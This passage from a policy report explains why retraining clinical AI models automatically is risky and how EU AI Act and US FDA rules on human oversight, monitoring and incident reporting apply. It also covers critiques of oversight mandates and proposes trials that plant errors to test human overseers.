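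### The risk of automatic retraining

Retraining an out-of-date model on recent patients, which software could do automatically, can make it underestimate risk because the recent records include the effects of the alert. In the invented example, 30% of flagged patients would have developed sepsis without early treatment, but only 15% did. A model retrained on those records would estimate the risk for such patients at 15%. If the hospital's alert threshold were 20%, alerts for these patients would stop, staff would no longer treat them early, and their sepsis rate would return to 30%. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that few developers account for this effect.

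The loop can also have the opposite effect. If alerts lead to more antibiotics and the hospital counts antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, retraining would make the model flag even more similar patients.

Frequent updates cause other problems. Guan and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on new cases gets worse at older ones. A model retrained during the first COVID-19 wave might have got worse at recognising bacterial sepsis just before ordinary patients came back. Dolin and colleagues add that continual updates can follow random noise, and that a model that keeps changing is hard to audit. If the software retrained itself every month, the smaller hospital in the worked example would never gather its 151 cases on a single version.

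It is safer for a hospital to treat a retrained model as a new product. It can run the new version silently beside the old one on the same patients, choose a new threshold, and let its AI committee decide whether to switch. Treatment still affects this comparison, because staff are responding to the old version's alerts. A patient whom only the old version flags may stay well because of that alert, and the new version would then be counted as correct for not flagging the patient. Before the committee approves the switch, clinicians should read the records of patients on whom the two versions disagree and check who received early treatment.

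## Oversight and monitoring duties in European and US law

Michigan's hospital could switch off its sepsis alert quickly because it already had a committee with the authority to do so. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to give somebody similar authority, and will require suppliers to keep measuring how their systems perform. US law has no general equivalent, but it regulates some AI as medical devices, mainly through checks before sale and incident reports afterwards.

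### Four duties in the AI Act

The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. When a hospital buys screening software, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 concerns design. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

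- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to overrule the system and switch it off, and leaves the rest to the provider and deployer. It does not require anyone to review a particular output, or the system to pass doubtful cases to a person. It sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

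Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The deployer must also monitor the system in use, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to follow a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The provider will often depend on the deployer for this data. For example, the vendor of a sepsis alert may have every score the system produced but still need the hospital's records to learn which patients developed sepsis.

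Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity and type. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only the breaches of rights, because device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one of the aims. Early detection depends on somebody recognising the incident and telling the provider.

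### When the duties start

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. That July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, policing and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

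The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear, because the Omnibus does not name them among the postponed provisions. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online copy of the Act, gives 2 August 2026 for incident reports. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028.

The central bank's reading makes more sense. The postponed provisions include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to say who would have to report until those rules apply. The Omnibus also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which would be odd if providers had needed the plans a year earlier.

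Systems already on the market are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after the starting date. The exemption covers new copies of the same model, so a vendor that first sells a mammogram reader in July 2028 could keep selling it for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

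This gives vendors a reason to delay an improvement or describe it as minor. The question could arise quickly, since the vendor changed its AI models three times during the German breast screening study.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some requirements for AI in products, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital's duty to assign competent people to oversight would remain.

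The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff, which has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems of every risk level. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A translation tool, a screening aid and a benefits chatbot

An organisation cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that, for example, only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never for one that profiles people.

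| System | Likely status under the draft | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Translates hospital leaflets | Probably not high-risk | Not covered |
| Translates applications for benefits | On the list, but exempt | Not covered |
| Reads mammograms | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Checks who is eligible for screening and invites them | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Gives a case handler legal answers about one person's claim | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
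| Tells a case handler facts, such as a claimant's age | On the list, but exempt | Not covered |
| Answers claimants' general questions | Probably not high-risk | Not covered |

The examples about benefits and invitations come from the European Commission's *Essential Services* page. The leaflet translator and the public chatbot do not appear there, so their status is an inference. Hospital leaflets do not seem to fall under any listed use, and a general translation tool is unlikely to count as a medical device. If so, these four articles contain nothing like the US rule that a qualified translator must review critical texts.

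The exemption for translated applications is hard to defend. The Commission exempts translation because it is an unavoidable step but does not decide whether the person is eligible. If a claimant writes that she has cared for her mother since March and the software writes May, she could lose two months of benefit, and a case handler who cannot read her language would not notice the error. The Commission exempts software that transcribes and summarises interviews partly because the case handler was in the room and can check the summary, a safeguard that is missing when the case handler has only a translated letter.

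A provider can't always keep the exemption by splitting a product into parts. If a translation module feeds a system that assesses eligibility, and together they materially influence the decision, the draft treats them as one high-risk system.

The European Commission sets two conditions for classifying AI that reads mammograms as high-risk. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. EU medical device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis.

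The draft also treats fraud-detection software for benefit claims as high-risk, even though a person investigates the claims it flags, because escalating a claim can itself delay or suspend the payment.

A chatbot that talks to claimants could do as much harm as one that advises staff. If it wrongly tells a claimant that they do not qualify, they may never apply, and there will be no decision to review or appeal. The Commission does not class a comparable tool for people filling in credit applications as high-risk.

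The European Commission invited comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* until 23 July 2026, so the final examples may differ.

### Medical devices in the United States

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so software that reads mammograms is still a device. The review condition depends on clinicians being able to check the advice, not on whether they actually do, which is the subject of the experiments on automation bias.

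If a product is a medical device, its manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on learning that it may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five working days if they must act urgently to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

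These reporting rules suit failures such as a pump stopping or a wire breaking. When software misses a cancer that a radiologist also misses, staff may see only an ordinary human error and not think to report the device.

Software changes more often than most devices, and a significant change normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to avoid this with a "predetermined change control plan", which works like this:

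1. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining a mammogram reader on images from a new machine.
2. It states how it will make and test each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

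Such a plan addresses one cause of drift, changes to the software itself. For example, it could require a vendor to test each new version on an archive of old mammograms before release. It does much less to address changes in patients or in how staff use the device, and manufacturers do not have to have a plan.

The FDA's 2025 request for comment on real-world performance covered those other causes. The agency asked which measures, data sources and warning signs people use to detect a decline, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results. The request is not binding, and the FDA would have to make a rule or attach conditions to particular devices to turn the answers into duties, because guidance would be only a recommendation.

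### Few plans, and few reports

Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after launch. Such reviews generally rely on public documents, so some manufacturers may have unpublished plans, and those with published plans may not carry them out. The figure is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the monitoring than that the other 91% of tools go unmonitored.

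Recalls and reports of harm also look rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of them, and 5.2% had at least one reported adverse event. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route.

AI devices may be safer, since many only display information. They may also have had less time to accumulate reports. People may fail to recognise the harm or to connect it with the software.

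There is good reason to suspect under-reporting. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database, on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also left out the main risks specific to AI, such as training data that do not represent the patients a device is used on. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices up to August 2024, drew on the same database, so its counts of harm have the same gaps.

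More diligent reporting would help, but even a complete list of injuries would not show how many patients the device had helped, or how many would have suffered the same injury without it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics think requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. They include the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

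According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them, such as spotting a wrong prediction. Yet he argues that the policies make it acceptable for governments to use algorithms that would otherwise be too flawed or controversial. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

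Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would, under Green's proposal, have to explain in writing why it was suitable, and show that the proposed oversight worked and that the algorithm improved people's decisions. If it could not, it should not use the algorithm. If it could, it would publish its reasons and wait for public review and democratic approval. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights would be unacceptable whoever supervised it.

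The evidence for the first step of the argument is more mixed than Green suggests. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, which fits the argument. But Allegheny's hotline workers often rejected incorrect scores, and German radiologists found extra cancers when prompted to look again. The second step still holds, because both effective and ineffective oversight can satisfy a general rule.

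The evidence Green asks for could be slow and expensive to collect. Even the Kenyan trial was far too small to detect a modest drop in treatment failures. Agencies also rarely have to show that their existing, entirely human decisions are sound, so a strict test for algorithms could keep a worse process in place. An agency could reduce both problems by running a limited trial before deciding on general use, as the Colorado county did with its child protection score.

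### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS identifies similar problems but puts more effort into fixing oversight. Its 2025 paper lists 12 assumptions that it considers wrong or misleading, each with an example.

| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand over unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
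| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists rated mammograms less accurately after wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Advisers could not change England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control |
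| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time, training and guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a domestic violence score |
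| Overseers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff, under pressure to meet targets, issued debt notices without proper review |

A list of failures can't show how often oversight fails, and some of these examples fit only loosely. The exam advisers, for instance, were not reviewing individual grades. The list is more useful as a source of questions to ask about a particular system.

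The AI Act addresses some of these problems better than others. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system, and Article 26 requires that they have training and authority. But Article 14 requires only that overseers remain aware of automation bias, and the physicians in Pakistan were still misled after a 20-hour course. The two articles address the Australian case even less well. Article 26 requires "necessary support", which could include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum time and does not forbid targets that reward speed.

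### Making oversight pass a test

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended requiring providers of high-risk systems to test human overseers as well as the software. The assessment before sale would include randomised trials of whether people use good advice and ignore or correct bad advice. The article also recommended that nobody use a version of a system if human oversight could not prevent its biases. It reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

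The final Act does not require such trials, although a provider could run one to support its claim that people can oversee the system. For the chatbot that answers case handlers' legal questions, a trial might work like this:

1. Experts choose past claims and agree on the right decision for each.
2. The researchers prepare the chatbot's answers, some correct and some wrong.
3. They randomly assign case handlers to decide the claims with or without the chatbot.
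4. They count how many wrong answers the case handlers reject and how many correct ones they accept.
5. They compare the decisions of both groups with each other and with what the chatbot alone would have decided.

The number of planted errors can be small. Suppose the regulator wants a catch rate above 60% and the true rate is 75%. A test with about 61 planted errors would have an 80% chance of showing that the case handlers meet the standard, and a 5% chance of passing a group whose true rate was exactly 60%. The test would need more errors if each case handler judged many of them, since one careless person could then affect much of the result.

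People behave differently when they know they are being tested, and a trial before launch would not capture a later rise in workload. Planting errors in ordinary work, as is done in airport screening, would show whether the catch rate drops after launch.

### Accountability, appeals and errors caught

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this and still want a person involved, partly because somebody should answer for a decision that takes away a family's income. But Green and the EDPS both warn that the person working most closely with the system can become a scapegoat. If a case handler has two minutes per claim, the manager who set that limit is a better person to hold responsible.

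Contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision about them, is a better argument. EU data protection law already lets people affected by certain fully automated decisions ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. This can work even if officials are poor at spotting errors unaided, because the person appealing brings new information. For example, a woman whose date was changed from March to May can tell the case handler the right date.

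Appeals help only people who know that something went wrong and are able to go through the process. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists a decision about them. The translation tool is exempt, so that duty would not cover it.

In some cases, overseers did catch errors. The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took control of autonomous cars in time, users who spotted ChatGPT's factual errors, and child welfare staff in the UK who corrected wrong advice. The UK example may be a mistaken reference to Allegheny's workers in Pennsylvania. Michigan's nurses also noticed that something had changed with the sepsis alert.

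These cases don't refute Green, who does not want governments to rely on algorithms alone. Green and the AI Act differ on what to presume about an oversight arrangement that nobody has tested. The Act presumes that oversight will help if the provider and deployer meet certain conditions, while Green would presume that it won't until somebody shows that it does.

### What a regulator can check

| Rule | What a regulator could check | What would need a study of outcomes |
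|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Whether users can reject an output and stop the system, and whether the instructions explain its limits | Whether overrides prevent more harm than they cause |
| Article 26 | Who the overseers are, their training and authority, and whether logs exist | Whether people are safer than with the system alone |
| Article 72 | Whether the provider has a plan, collects the data and acts on them | Whether monitoring protects people from a decline |
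| Article 73 and US incident reports | Whether a known incident reached the authority on time | How much harm the system causes or prevents overall |
| US plans for updates | Whether the new version passed the agreed tests | Whether patients do better or worse after the update |

The middle column still matters because an inspector who finds no stop button, no trained staff or no monitoring plan has found a real fault, and can act before anybody gathers years of data. The inspector could also ask for evidence that falls between the two columns, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that human overseers catch, although the Act does not require deployers to measure this.

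The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for some outcomes. A cancer missed at screening may not appear for two years. If the hospital deleted the log after six months and kept no other record, nobody could find out whether the software had flagged the scan and a radiologist had dismissed it. Other laws may require hospitals to keep records for longer, but a regulator should check that those records include the AI's output and the clinician's response.

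Regulators need a comparison to interpret even complete records of harm. In the Swedish breast screening trial, the group screened without AI had slightly more cancers diagnosed between screenings than the AI group. A regulator who saw only the AI group's cancers might have thought the system dangerous.
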